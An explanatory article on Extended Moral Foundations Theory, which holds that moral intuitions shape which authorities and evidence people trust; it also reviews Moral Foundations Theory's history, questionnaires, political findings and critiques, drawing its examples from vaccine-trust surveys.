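# Extended Moral Foundations Theory: How Moral Intuitions Shape Which Authorities and Evidence People Trust

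## What the theory claims and the terms it uses

Extended Moral Foundations Theory proposes that people's moral intuitions determine which authorities and evidence they find plausible, before they have reasoned about anything. It builds on Moral Foundations Theory, in which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues hold that people judge right and wrong through a few intuitive concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and that the strength of each concern varies from person to person. The extended theory also adds to this list of concerns.

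The theory is meant to explain disagreements like this one. Suppose that in early November 2025 two American parents, neither of whom has read any studies on vaccines and autism, open the same page on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's public health agency. Both read that studies have shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism". One parent believes it and books a vaccination appointment. The other thinks the agency is hiding something and doesn't book one.

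The parents are hypothetical, but US adults are split in the same way. On 20 November the CDC replaced its statement that vaccines do not cause autism with a new one, which said the evidence doesn't support that claim because research has not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA than CDC*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey conducted a few days later that asked 1,006 US adults which statement came closer to their own view. Overall, 52% chose the old statement, 30% chose the new one, and most of the rest were unsure. Democrats preferred the old statement by 74% to 14%, while Republicans preferred the new one by 48% to 33%.

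This doesn't show that anyone was accepting or rejecting what the CDC said. The question, as worded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Omnibus SSRS* (2025), doesn't mention the agency, and half of the respondents said they didn't know which sentence was on the CDC's site at the time. Most respondents were probably reporting a belief they already had. The researchers recorded party and age but not moral outlook, so the gap could come from moral concerns, party loyalty, the news people watch, or a mixture of these.

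### Why checking has to stop somewhere

A parent who doubts the CDC's old sentence could start checking it personally by reading the studies. But every study rests on medical records that somebody else kept, diagnoses that other doctors made, and statistical methods that the parent would have to learn from a textbook. The parent would then need a reason to believe the textbook's author. Philosophers call this the regress of reasons, in which every reason for a belief needs another reason behind it.

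Such a series can run on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at something with no further support. Foundationalists think that stopping can be legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, they hold that some "basic" beliefs are justified without depending on any other beliefs. Infinitists disagree, because they think every reason is open to further challenge. But even they grant, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, that every chain of reasons anyone actually cites comes to an end. Both sides therefore agree that people do stop, and a psychological theory of trust needs only that claim.

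People also stop early because there is far too much to check. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) estimates that getting through a brief, nontechnical summary of human knowledge in a single language would take 143 years of full-time work, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) wrote that much of the evidence relevant to his own beliefs was out of reach without long specialised training, and that in any case "intellect is too small and life too short". He concluded that relying on experts is the rational choice, since a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists rely on other scientists for the same reasons.

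Daniel Schwabe, who originated the extended theory, described the steps of this process with a colleague seven years before the theory had its name. Their paper, *A Framework to Support the Trust Process in News and Social Media* (Laufer and Schwabe, 2018), describes a reader who meets a claim for the first time. The reader can observe the fact directly or trust the source, which means expecting it to be right because it has consistently been right before. Otherwise, the source has to offer evidence, which is itself a claim made by a third party that the source thinks the reader trusts more. If the reader doubts the third party too, the chain grows until it reaches someone whose word the reader accepts, and the reader's trust in everything earlier in the chain then depends on that last party.

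The CDC cited studies on its page, presumably hoping that readers who doubt officials would believe researchers. But a parent who thinks drug companies bought the researchers is no closer to believing the page.

Some societies have official points where the chain stops. Laufer and Schwabe mention notaries and records offices, which have what lawyers call "public faith", meaning that whatever they certify about certain kinds of fact counts as true by convention. Public faith stops the chain only for people who grant it. Barack Obama's birth certificate legally settled that he was a US citizen, but many Americans still doubted his citizenship, questioning whether the certificate was genuine.

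Anyone who has to act must at some point stop checking and trust something. Laufer and Schwabe define trusting something as relying on its truth without further analysis, and they argue that trust is all or nothing at the moment of action. A parent who feels 70% sure about a vaccine must still either have the child vaccinated or not.

### Authorities, anchors and intuitions

An *epistemic authority* is a person or institution whose word someone accepts as a reason to believe. The "someone" matters, because the definition leaves open whether the authority deserves it. A quack is an epistemic authority to his patients. To trust a speaker's word just is to ascribe authority to the speaker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, and hearers do this although any speaker is capable of lies and mistakes. (Confusingly, "authority" is also the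 name of one of the moral foundations, the one concerned with rank and tradition. A person can care little about rank and still take a doctor's word about a rash.)

A *trust anchor* is a source or belief that someone accepts without further support, where their checking stops. Many epistemic authorities are not anchors. If a parent believes a paediatrician only because a medical board licensed her, the paediatrician is an authority and the board is the anchor. Unlike a foundationalist's basic belief, an anchor does not have to be justified.

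Anchors can also give way quickly. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) reports a poll of 2,205 US adults, taken a year into new federal leadership of the country's health agencies. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34%, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 63% to 67%. Democrats' moral concerns probably did not change that much in twelve months, so the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person's moral outlook permanently determines which authorities they trust. A defender of the theory can answer that the concerns stayed the same while the agency's leaders changed, so the same concerns led people to a different judgment. The poll is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with party loyalty alone.

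The remaining two terms describe mental processes in the person doing the trusting. A *moral intuition* is a judgement of right or wrong that arrives quickly, without conscious steps of reasoning. *Explicit reasoning* is the slower process of reaching a conclusion from reasons, by steps that the person is aware of and could state. For example, most people feel at once that lying is wrong, but when asked what they would tell a killer who wants to know where his intended victims are, some reason their way, reluctantly, to the view that a lie is acceptable in that case. Both intuitions and reasoning may be right or wrong.

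### Four separate claims

In the 2018 framework all readers apply rules of their own to incoming information, and Laufer and Schwabe left it to future work to find out which unstated rules people actually use. Moral intuition can be read as Schwabe's later answer. Schwabe (2025), in *The MEVIR Framework*, describes rapid, automatic moral intuitions that "anchor reasoning". A second paper followed within three weeks. There Schwabe (2025), in *The MEVIR 2 Framework*, argues that people with different moral outlooks find different facts compelling, and that they select different authorities, evidential standards and trust anchors. There is a lot in those few phrases. Taken apart, they come to four claims, which form a chain:

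1. Moral intuitions come before explicit reasoning. A parent feels that there is something wrong with injecting a healthy baby, and the reasons turn up afterwards.
2. Moral intuitions colour beliefs about facts. Because the injection feels wrong, the parent also comes to think of it as dangerous.
3. Moral intuitions affect which authorities seem trustworthy. A doctor who talks about keeping the body pure seems to know more than one who talks about protecting the public.
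4. Moral intuitions affect which evidence counts. One mother's account of how her son changed after his injections outweighs a very large study.

Each of these claims can be true or false on its own. Moral intuitions might come first without affecting factual beliefs. For example, many people could feel instantly that compulsory vaccination is wrong and still estimate a vaccine's risks correctly. Someone could prefer experts who share their values but still judge two trials by sample size, as everyone else does. The later claims could hold even if the one about speed is false, because a moral conviction reached over years might distort factual beliefs just as much as a gut feeling.

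In the Annenberg survey, Democrats and Republicans differed far more in their beliefs about a fact than in their trust in an institution. They were 41 points apart on whether there is no link between vaccines and autism, but 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were confident in the CDC as a source on vaccine safety, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, disagreed about a vaccine, both parties would favour the AMA, Democrats by 43% to 18% and Republicans by 31% to 13%, though a third of Republicans would accept neither, against 8% of Democrats. Given the Harvard figures, the near-equal confidence in the CDC may only mark the moment when falling trust among Democrats crossed the steadier trust among Republicans, but even so, the gap in belief did not predict the gap in trust.

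The four claims together are also less likely to be true than any one of them. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being right and the chances were independent, the chance that all four were right would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The chances probably aren't independent, which would raise the figure. If intuition affects factual beliefs, for instance, it could plausibly affect trust too. But good evidence that moral intuition is fast only partly supports the claim about authorities.

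Each claim needs its own test. To find out whether intuition comes before reasoning, experimenters can hurry or distract people and see whether their moral verdicts change. To find out whether moral intuition affects factual beliefs, they need to change how wrong an act seems without changing anything that bears on its risks, then ask people about the risks. For trust in authorities, they need to vary an expert's apparent values while keeping the credentials and message the same. For trust in evidence, they should keep the source the same and vary the kind of evidence or the moral terms around it. A survey showing that people with strong purity concerns distrust a health agency is weak support for any of these claims, because religion or political party could explain both the concerns and the distrust.

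### The name, and a tool with a similar one

The name "Extended Moral Foundations Theory" comes from two papers that Schwabe, a computer scientist by background, posted on 2 and 20 December 2025. In both, the theory is one part of a larger model of how people decide what to trust, alongside an account of how people gather evidence and a theory of intellectual character. The second paper also draws on Morality as Cooperation, a rival account of where moral values come from. Schwabe illustrates the model with case studies of vaccination mandates and climate policy, and proposes longitudinal studies, which would follow the same people over time. The case studies can show how the model would describe a dispute, but they can't show that anyone's moral intuitions caused their choice of expert. That evidence has to come from experiments, most of which psychologists ran before the name existed.

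Despite its name, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary is separate from the extended theory. It is a tool for finding moral language in text, and *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* describes how its developers built it from annotations by a large sample of human coders. A researcher could use it to measure how much a newspaper's vaccine coverage uses the language of loyalty or harm. Its developers report that it outperforms earlier tools of this kind, but that result is not evidence for or against Schwabe's claims about trust.

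### Describing judgements without endorsing them

Moral Foundations Theory and its extended version are descriptive accounts of how people judge. A concern can be an old and widespread part of human psychology without being a good guide to anything. Of the two parents reading the CDC's page, one was right. Decades of studies show no link between vaccines and autism, as the AMA repeated when the CDC changed its wording, and the other parent's moral outlook doesn't change that. Tracing a belief to moral intuition doesn't refute it either. The parent who believed the page also has moral intuitions, and may have trusted the agency on equally thin grounds.

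Schwabe goes beyond description in one respect, by judging what counts as good and bad thinking. Both papers treat cognitive biases as failures of intellectual virtue, and Schwabe hopes for software that would help people notice their own biases. Schwabe takes these judgements from the theory of intellectual character, and a list of moral foundations could not supply them.

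## The original moral foundations

Schwabe took the moral foundations from earlier work, and the list began with an argument about how many basic concerns morality has. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the late 1960s, thought justice was the only one. He gave children dilemmas and studied how their answers changed as they grew up, focusing on their reasons. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that would save his wife's life. Kohlberg concluded that children in every culture come to understand justice better as they practise seeing things from other people's side. Some also learn to respect authority or value group loyalty along the way, but he regarded this as a stage to grow out of.

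The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought Kohlberg's followers were studying only the part of morality that secular Western societies talk about most. After research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, he proposed that people around the world use three moral languages. The ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice; the ethic of community concerns duty, respect and loyalty; and the ethic of divinity concerns purity and sin. This history comes from *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues' long review of their own theory.

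Haidt had worked with Shweder, and his co-author Craig Joseph studied ideas of virtue in different cultures. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) based their list on five works: two on what all human societies share, two on how values differ between cultures, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They noted the social situations that each author said provoke clear approval or disapproval in people or chimpanzees, and counted how many works mentioned each one.

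Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five works that Haidt and Joseph surveyed for their 2004 list. Purity did not, but they added it based on their own and others' research, noting how much of the moral law of Judaism, Hinduism and Islam regulates food, sex, washing and the handling of corpses. The 2004 list therefore has four entries, and a footnote names loyalty to one's group as the best candidate for a fifth. Their 2007 chapter, published in Spanish as *La mente moral* (2022), includes loyalty and refers to five sets of intuitions in its title.

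Counting mentions in five works can identify concerns that scholars have already noticed, but it can't show that the list is complete or that its entries are psychologically distinct.

### What each foundation responds to

Haidt and his colleagues think of a foundation as a readiness to feel a certain kind of approval or disapproval when certain things happen between people. They argue that each one evolved because it helped our ancestors with a recurring problem. A foundation's original triggers are the things that set off the reaction in the ancestral world, and its current triggers are the things that set it off today. The table follows the 2013 version of the theory, in which purity is called "sanctity".

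| Foundation | Problem our ancestors faced | Original triggers | Current triggers | Emotions | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and raising children | Suffering, distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Caring, kindness |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Fairness, justice, trustworthiness |
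| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Threats or challenges to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors | Loyalty, patriotism, self-sacrifice |
| Authority | Building useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, "deviant sexuality" | Disgust | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness |

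The care foundation, for example, evolved because human children stay helpless for years, and mothers who quickly noticed that a child was hungry or hurt, and wanted to help, raised more children to adulthood. But other people's children, puppies, stuffed animals and strangers in a news story also trigger this reaction. Similarly, a vending machine that swallows a dollar makes people angry in the way a cheat would, although a machine cannot cheat anyone. The purity row likewise lists what triggers disgust in some people, and does not imply that immigrants or sexual minorities deserve that reaction.

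The column of current triggers is loosely defined. In 2004 the examples for purity were taboo ideas such as communism and racism, and by 2013 they were immigration and sexuality. A parent's objection to a vaccine could go in the purity row (a foreign substance in the body), the care row (a crying baby) or, less obviously, the fairness row (drug companies making money from a captive public). The table is therefore more useful for describing a moral reaction afterwards than for predicting one.

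The table puts "respected professionals" in the authority row, which implies that people who care a lot about authority should be readier than others to take a doctor's or an agency's word. That looks doubtful, because conservatives on average score higher on authority than liberals do, yet Republicans in the Annenberg survey were no more confident in the CDC than Democrats were. Perhaps trust depends on whose rank a person recognises, and the strength of the foundation doesn't determine that.

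Researchers usually sort the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the *individualizing foundations*, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the *binding foundations*, because they hold groups together.

### The theory's four commitments

Graham and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims, and accept that it would have to go if psychologists disproved any of them.

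Moral Foundations Theory claims that the moral mind has an innate first draft. "Innate" here means organised in advance of experience, which still allows a lot of later change. The theory draws an analogy with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. The monkeys watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to either a plastic snake or plastic flowers. A single viewing taught them to fear the snake but not the flowers. Graham and colleagues suspect that moral learning is similarly lopsided. In their example, children learn to want revenge from a few angry role models, while two decades of Sunday sermons may not teach them to love their enemies. The analogy is reasonable, but the experiment is evidence only about fear.

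The theory also claims that culture shapes people's innate moral intuitions. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult she will bow to a respected politician without thinking about it. A girl in a secular American household starts with the same readiness to notice rank but gets none of this practice, and may grow up with anti-authoritarian values. Some cultures work against a foundation, as Nazi Germany did when it turned compassion into the vice of "softness". The theory therefore allows people to differ enormously in which foundations they rely on.

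Intuitionists claim that quick feelings come first and reasoning mostly follows. Haidt and Joseph write that most people decide within a second or two whether Heinz should steal the drug, and then search for arguments to support their decision. Graham and colleagues add that people reason largely to defend their judgements to others. The intuitionist claim is also the first in Schwabe's chain, and it could be true whatever the list of foundations turns out to be.

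The last claim is pluralism, which holds that there are several moral foundations. Haidt and Joseph compare them to taste receptors. The tongue has only five kinds, but cooks around the world have used them to create thousands of cuisines. Graham and colleagues say they don't know how many foundations there are: "maybe only 5, but certainly more than one".

Schwabe's claims about trust don't depend on all four. Even if children learned every moral concern from parents and schools and none were innate, those concerns could still come to mind quickly and make one expert sound more plausible than another.

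### Is any of it innate?

Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, and in 2013 Graham and colleagues responded with five criteria for calling something a foundation. They illustrated each with fairness, which they think passes them all:

1. People apply the concern to third parties, condemning acts that cost them nothing personally. Hunter-gatherers and college room-mates both gossip about people who take more than their share.
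2. Violations set off fast, emotional reactions. When children receive unequal shares, the disadvantaged child's face often shows it within a second.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal. Nobody has yet found a society in which reciprocity is not an important moral concern.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, ideally from other primates and from infants too young for anyone to have taught them.
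5. An existing evolutionary theory explains how the concern helped those who had it. For fairness this is the theory of reciprocal altruism, in which animals gain by trading favours and punishing cheats.

The evidence of innate preparedness varies across the foundations. In 2013 Graham and colleagues could cite studies of both infants and other primates for care and for loyalty. For fairness they had infant studies, but the primate evidence was mostly anecdotal, and other researchers disputed the few laboratory results. For authority they had evidence from primates but knew of no infant research, and for purity they had no evidence from infants or primates. They presume that purity evolved last, perhaps alongside religion in the past one or two hundred thousand years. They also note that children invent games about contagion ("cooties") at around seven or eight, when disgust becomes pronounced,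 and that American adults do nothing to encourage these games. But a seven-year-old has had years to learn about germs and dirt. The weak evidence for purity matters for the extended theory because purity seems to be the foundation that best fits worries about injecting babies.

In 2011, the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that a theory of innate moral modules, small mental mechanisms that each specialise in one kind of problem, needs support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, or must at least fit with them. Otherwise, they said, it is mere "hand waving". Nobody had found a brain circuit for loyalty or a gene for purity.

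Graham and colleagues accepted developmental psychology as a fair test of their theory but rejected the demand that they identify specific genes and neural circuits. They noted that geneticists couldn't find a set of genes that together explained even 5% of the variation in people's height, so it was absurd to expect them to find genes for loyalty, which depends far more on culture. Psychologists had also learned, without first locating the genes responsible, that nearly all personality traits are heritable.

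The example of height is out of date, but it still supports the general point that a trait can be innate before anyone can explain how. Scientists knew that height was heritable long before 2022, when Loïc Yengo and colleagues, using genetic data from 5.4 million people, reported common variants that account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Finding these variants took a much larger sample than earlier studies had used.

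Some of the developmental evidence has weakened as well. For care, Graham and colleagues relied on experiments in which babies watched one character help another up a hill and a third push it back down, and then mostly reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories repeated this experiment, in a study published by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues in 2024, 49% of the babies chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In other studies, infants notice unfair divisions and prefer members of their own group. So there is some support for an innate first draft of fairness and loyalty, weaker support than before for care, and very little for purity.

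### Measuring the foundations

In 2011, Graham, Brian Nosek and colleagues introduced the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to score and compare people. It has thirty scored items, six for each foundation.

Half of the questionnaire's items ask how relevant certain considerations are to the person's judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The considerations include whether someone suffered emotionally (care), acted unfairly (fairness), betrayed their group (loyalty), showed a lack of respect for authority, or did something disgusting (purity). The other half are statements to agree or disagree with, also from 0 to 5, such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society", "I am proud of my country's history" and "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". An unscored question about whether it matters morally that someone was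 good at maths catches people who aren't reading. A person's *foundation score* is the average of their six answers on that foundation.

The MFQ score reflects what people think they care about. Graham and colleagues state that a questionnaire can measure only the morality a person has developed, not the innate foundations directly. The MFQ also works better in some populations than in others, which is one reason researchers published a revised version, the MFQ-2, in 2023.

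People rate each item on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) separately, so they can score high on every foundation, and this affects the results. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* reports a preregistered study that compared the MFQ with a task built on trade-offs between foundations. The correlation between fairness and conservatism was −.30 on the questionnaire and −.47 on the task. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

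Foundation scores contain information that political labels leave out. Graham, Nosek and colleagues matched 27 social groups to foundations, such as police officers to authority, members of the American Civil Liberties Union to fairness, and virgins to purity. They then asked people how they felt about each group. The best predictor of a person's attitude to a group was their score on the matching foundation, even after the researchers controlled for ideology. This is about as close as the early research came to the extended theory's question, since people also have to decide whether to believe the police. But the study measured how people felt about a group, which is different from whether they believed what its members said.

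### Liberals and conservatives

The theory's best-known finding is that liberals rely on care and fairness much more than on the other three foundations, while conservatives weight all five more evenly. Haidt and Graham first made a stronger claim in *When morality opposes justice* (2007), that conservatives have many moral concerns which liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". The finding comes from *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), in which Graham, Haidt and Nosek tested a milder version using four methods. Participants rated the relevance of moral considerations, judged moral statements, and said how much money they would want to violate a foundation, for instance by kicking a dog in the head. The researchers also counted moral words in the sermons of liberal and conservative churches.

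The political difference in relevance ratings has been replicated, but at a smaller size. In *Many labs 2* (2018), laboratories repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and got a significant result in the original direction for 54% of the findings. One of these was that conservatives rate the binding concerns as more relevant than liberals do, though the standardised effect was 0.29, down from 0.52 in the original. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

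The sermon findings have replicated much less well. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, ran two large replications in religious settings and six extensions to politics, the media and organisations. Only 30% of the tests succeeded, and the effects were on average 38 times smaller than the originals. People on the left and right report different moral concerns on questionnaires, but they seem to use much the same words when they talk about morality elsewhere.

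The best source on the size of the difference is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) covered 89 samples with 33,804 independent participants, plus another 192,870 people who had filled in the questionnaire on YourMorals.org, the website Haidt's group uses to collect data. Much of the evidence that made the finding famous came from that website. The basic pattern held in both sets of data, but the effects were about twice as large in the website data, according to *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (Young, 2021), a report on the study for the British Psychological Society. The likely reason is that people who seek out a website about morality are unusually interested in politics.

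Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, did the same for 96,851 people in 91 countries and territories and got effects much like those of Kivikangas and colleagues. These are the pooled correlations with being conservative or right-wing:

| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −.15 | 2% |
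| Fairness | −.24 | 6% |
| Loyalty | .28 | 8% |
| Authority | .39 | 15% |
| Purity | .36 | 13% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Even for authority, political self-placement leaves about 85% of the variation between people unexplained, and for care the left and right barely differ. A person's politics are therefore a poor guide to their foundation scores. Some of the studies in the pool used the website's data, which inflated the correlations for every foundation except fairness.

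Some groups also don't fit the average pattern. Young reports that in the independent samples, conservative women cared about harm as much as liberal women did, and only the men differed by politics. Among Black Americans, the link between conservatism and the authority and purity scores was very weak. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas wrote that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ at all. Castilla-Estévez found that the correlations were stronger in individualistic countries and weaker in traditional ones. When Haidt and colleagues sorted over 20,000 American respondents by their five scores in 2009, only two of the four resulting groups looked like textbook liberals and conservatives. The other two, libertarians who scored low on everything and a "religious left" who scored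 fairly high on everything, made up 59% of the sample.

Some of the difference may also depend on whom people have in mind. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, ran two preregistered experiments with 958 people, varying which group the moral questions were about. Conservatives still endorsed the binding foundations more, but both sides endorsed the foundations more strongly when the questions concerned their own political camp. The two sides are also closer than the 2007 paper would suggest when they judge individuals. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues asked people to judge how moral 40 of the most influential figures of the twentieth century were. Liberals and conservatives both based their judgments mainly on how far each figure embodied care, fairness and purity, while loyalty made no difference to their judgments, even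 among conservatives.

Liberals and conservatives differ in what they say matters morally. The difference is modest and varies a good deal between populations, and because it is a correlation, it doesn't show whether moral concerns shape politics or the reverse.

### Does everything come down to harm?

The psychologists Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and their colleagues think there is only one moral foundation, harm. On their account, people judge an act immoral when they perceive someone deliberately harming a vulnerable victim, even if others would see no harm. Loyalty, authority and purity are then labels for different kinds of perceived harm: treason endangers the country, disobedience endangers public order, and sexual sin damages the family or the soul. The writer Sam Harris made a similar point, suggesting that desecrating a Quran offends believers because they expect it to bring harm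 on them or their people, in this world or the next.

Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested the idea in 2014 on acts that are supposed to be wrong but harmless, the cases the one-foundation view most needs to explain. Across five studies, people tended to see victims in these acts, and thinking about the acts automatically brought harm to mind. This suggests that the victims were not just an excuse people made up afterwards, since that should have taken some effort.

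Gray's book *Outraged* (2025) applies this to politics. He argues that liberals and conservatives have the same harm-based moral mind and fight because they disagree about who is most vulnerable. In an argument over abortion, for example, one side sees mainly a vulnerable woman and the other a vulnerable unborn child. *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2025), a manuscript with Gray as senior author, describes a general pattern in which liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and powerful oppressors, while conservatives tend to see vulnerability as spread more evenly across individuals.

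Graham and colleagues replied to the early version of this view in 2013. They grant that harm may be the most typical moral concern, but they think Gray makes the theory work by stretching "harm" to cover anything that anyone thinks is bad. They also list findings that they say a single process can't explain. One of the weaker ones is that feeling disgust for an unrelated reason, such as a bad smell, makes moral judgements harsher. A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin put this effect at 0.11 on the same scale as the Many Labs figures, and at about zero after allowing for unpublished null results.

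Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe asked people to judge assault and incest, each committed either on purpose or by accident. Intent made a large difference to judgements of assault and much less to judgements of incest, so someone who unknowingly slept with a sibling still seemed to have done something wrong. This is a problem for Kurt Gray's template of moral judgement, in which a deliberate agent harms a victim. He could answer that people see harm in incest whatever the couple knew, but then the template would no longer need a deliberate agent.

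The dispute depends largely on whether researchers can measure harm without asking people what they think is wrong. If "harm" means whatever the person judging finds harmful, and people call things harmful because they disapprove of them, the one-foundation view is close to true by definition. The 2014 experiments measured quick associations to avoid this problem. They show that perceived harm goes with moral judgement far more widely than the five-foundation view would suggest, but they don't show that harm is all there is to moral judgement.

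The two views explain differently how moral intuition influences beliefs about facts. On Haidt's view, a parent can feel that a vaccine defiles a baby's body and then come to believe that it is dangerous. On Gray's view, seeing the danger is already part of feeling that the injection is wrong. Either way, the parent will probably trust a doctor who takes the danger seriously, so it is hard to distinguish the two theories by studying which experts people trust.

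## Proposed additions to the list of foundations

Kurt Gray thinks the theory needs only one of its five foundations. Other critics think it has too few, and Haidt's group has partly agreed. The group split fairness into two foundations in 2023, and it considers liberty, honour and ownership good candidates for the list. Oliver Scott Curry would rather replace the list with one derived from the mathematics of cooperation.

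Each concern added to the list gives the extended theory one more possible reason why somebody distrusts an agency. The addition helps if people who hold the concern strongly behave differently from people who don't. Otherwise, the longer list only makes it easier to explain any decision after the fact.

### Liberty

Libertarians scored low on all five foundations in the 2009 study, and they complained that the list left out what mattered most to them. Low scores on all five can mean that a person has weak moral convictions, or that the questionnaire doesn't cover the convictions they have.

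In *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (2012), Ravi Iyer, Haidt and colleagues used 16 measures from YourMorals.org to compare 11,994 self-described libertarians with liberals and conservatives. The libertarians endorsed individual liberty more strongly than the other two groups and every other moral principle more weakly. Their thinking was also more cerebral and less emotional, and they felt less connected to other people.

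The first of these results is close to true by definition, since people who call themselves libertarians are already saying that liberty matters to them. Their weaker endorsement of everything else is more informative, because being a libertarian doesn't require it. But the participants were volunteers on a website whose data exaggerates political differences.

Haidt made liberty the sixth foundation in his book *The Righteous Mind* (2012), and he meant it to apply to everyone. According to a version of the book's table in *Navigating conflict and difference in medical education*, liberty addressed our ancestors' problem of staying free from dominant members of society, and its original triggers included bullies. People feel resentment at being pushed around, which can unite them against an oppressor and often conflicts with the authority foundation. The theory's originators still call liberty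 a candidate foundation, and their 2023 questionnaire does not measure it.

Liberty accounts for resentment of being told what to do, which the original five foundations explain poorly. A parent can believe that a vaccine is perfectly safe and still be furious that a school requires it. Liberty explains opposition to the mandate, but it doesn't by itself explain disbelief in what an agency says. Disbelief arises only if people who resent the order also come to doubt the facts behind it.

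### Problems with the old questionnaire

Researchers expect a person who agrees strongly with one care question to tend to agree with the others. They measure this internal consistency on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and conventionally want at least .70. The original MFQ often falls short. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports values of .66 for care, .64 for fairness and .78 to .86 for the three binding foundations in a sample of 840 Americans and Indians. "WEIRD" is short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study. In most less WEIRD populations, consistency is especially low for care and fairness, and usually below .70 for loyalty and authority too.

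An inconsistent score is very noisy, and noise hides real relationships. If fairness affected which experts people trust, a study using the old questionnaire could easily miss the effect.

Scores also have to mean the same thing in different places. If an item about "unnatural" acts makes people in one country think of sex and people in another think of pollution, the two countries could get different average purity scores without differing in how much they care about purity. Psychologists call this requirement *measurement invariance*. In 2020 Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested a 20-item version of the MFQ in 27 countries and concluded that it lacked the invariance needed to compare them. A 2019 study by Burak Doğruyol and colleagues had found the same short version stable, but it sorted societies into only two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. In Iran, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found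 that the five-part structure didn't hold, and they had trouble translating some items into Farsi, including the one about unnatural acts.

Researchers disagree about how many things the MFQ measures. Curry wrote that studies typically find two clusters of answers, one combining care and fairness, the other combining loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues cite several studies in which five clusters fitted better than two. Both sides accept that the fit of five clusters falls short of the usual standard. In 2021, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates analysed 11,496 people's answers and got an acceptable fit only by splitting loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity into purity and sanctity.

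These faults most affect comparisons of average scores between countries. Within one country, the main problem is the noise, which tends to make correlations, such as the one between authority and conservatism in the United States, look weaker than they are.

### Equality and proportionality

Suppose two friends earn $90 selling cakes, and one worked six hours while the other worked three. A fair split is $45 each according to *equality*, the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes. It is $60 and $30 according to *proportionality*, the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution.

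The original fairness foundation leaned towards equality. The old questionnaire included, for example, the statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money and poor children none. That probably made fairness look more like a liberal concern than it is. By 2011 Haidt's group was putting more weight on proportionality, which most people endorse, conservatives slightly more than liberals. But critics argued that the theory now neglected people's objections to inequality, and in 2019 Peter Meindl and colleagues found that equality and proportionality were separable beliefs. A person can hold both, for example by supporting merit pay and higher taxes to help the poor.

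Atari and colleagues built a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, around this distinction, in three studies covering 25 populations.

In the first study, the team developed the questions with 3,360 participants in five countries. It wrote 116 statements and tested them on Americans and Indians, then cut them to 90, then 71, then 50 as it added samples from Iran, Ecuador and China. The Iranian sample stopped at 100 because economic sanctions prevented the team from paying participants. The team dropped the old "how relevant is this to you" questions, which had lowered consistency and confused some researchers. Participants instead rated how well each statement described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

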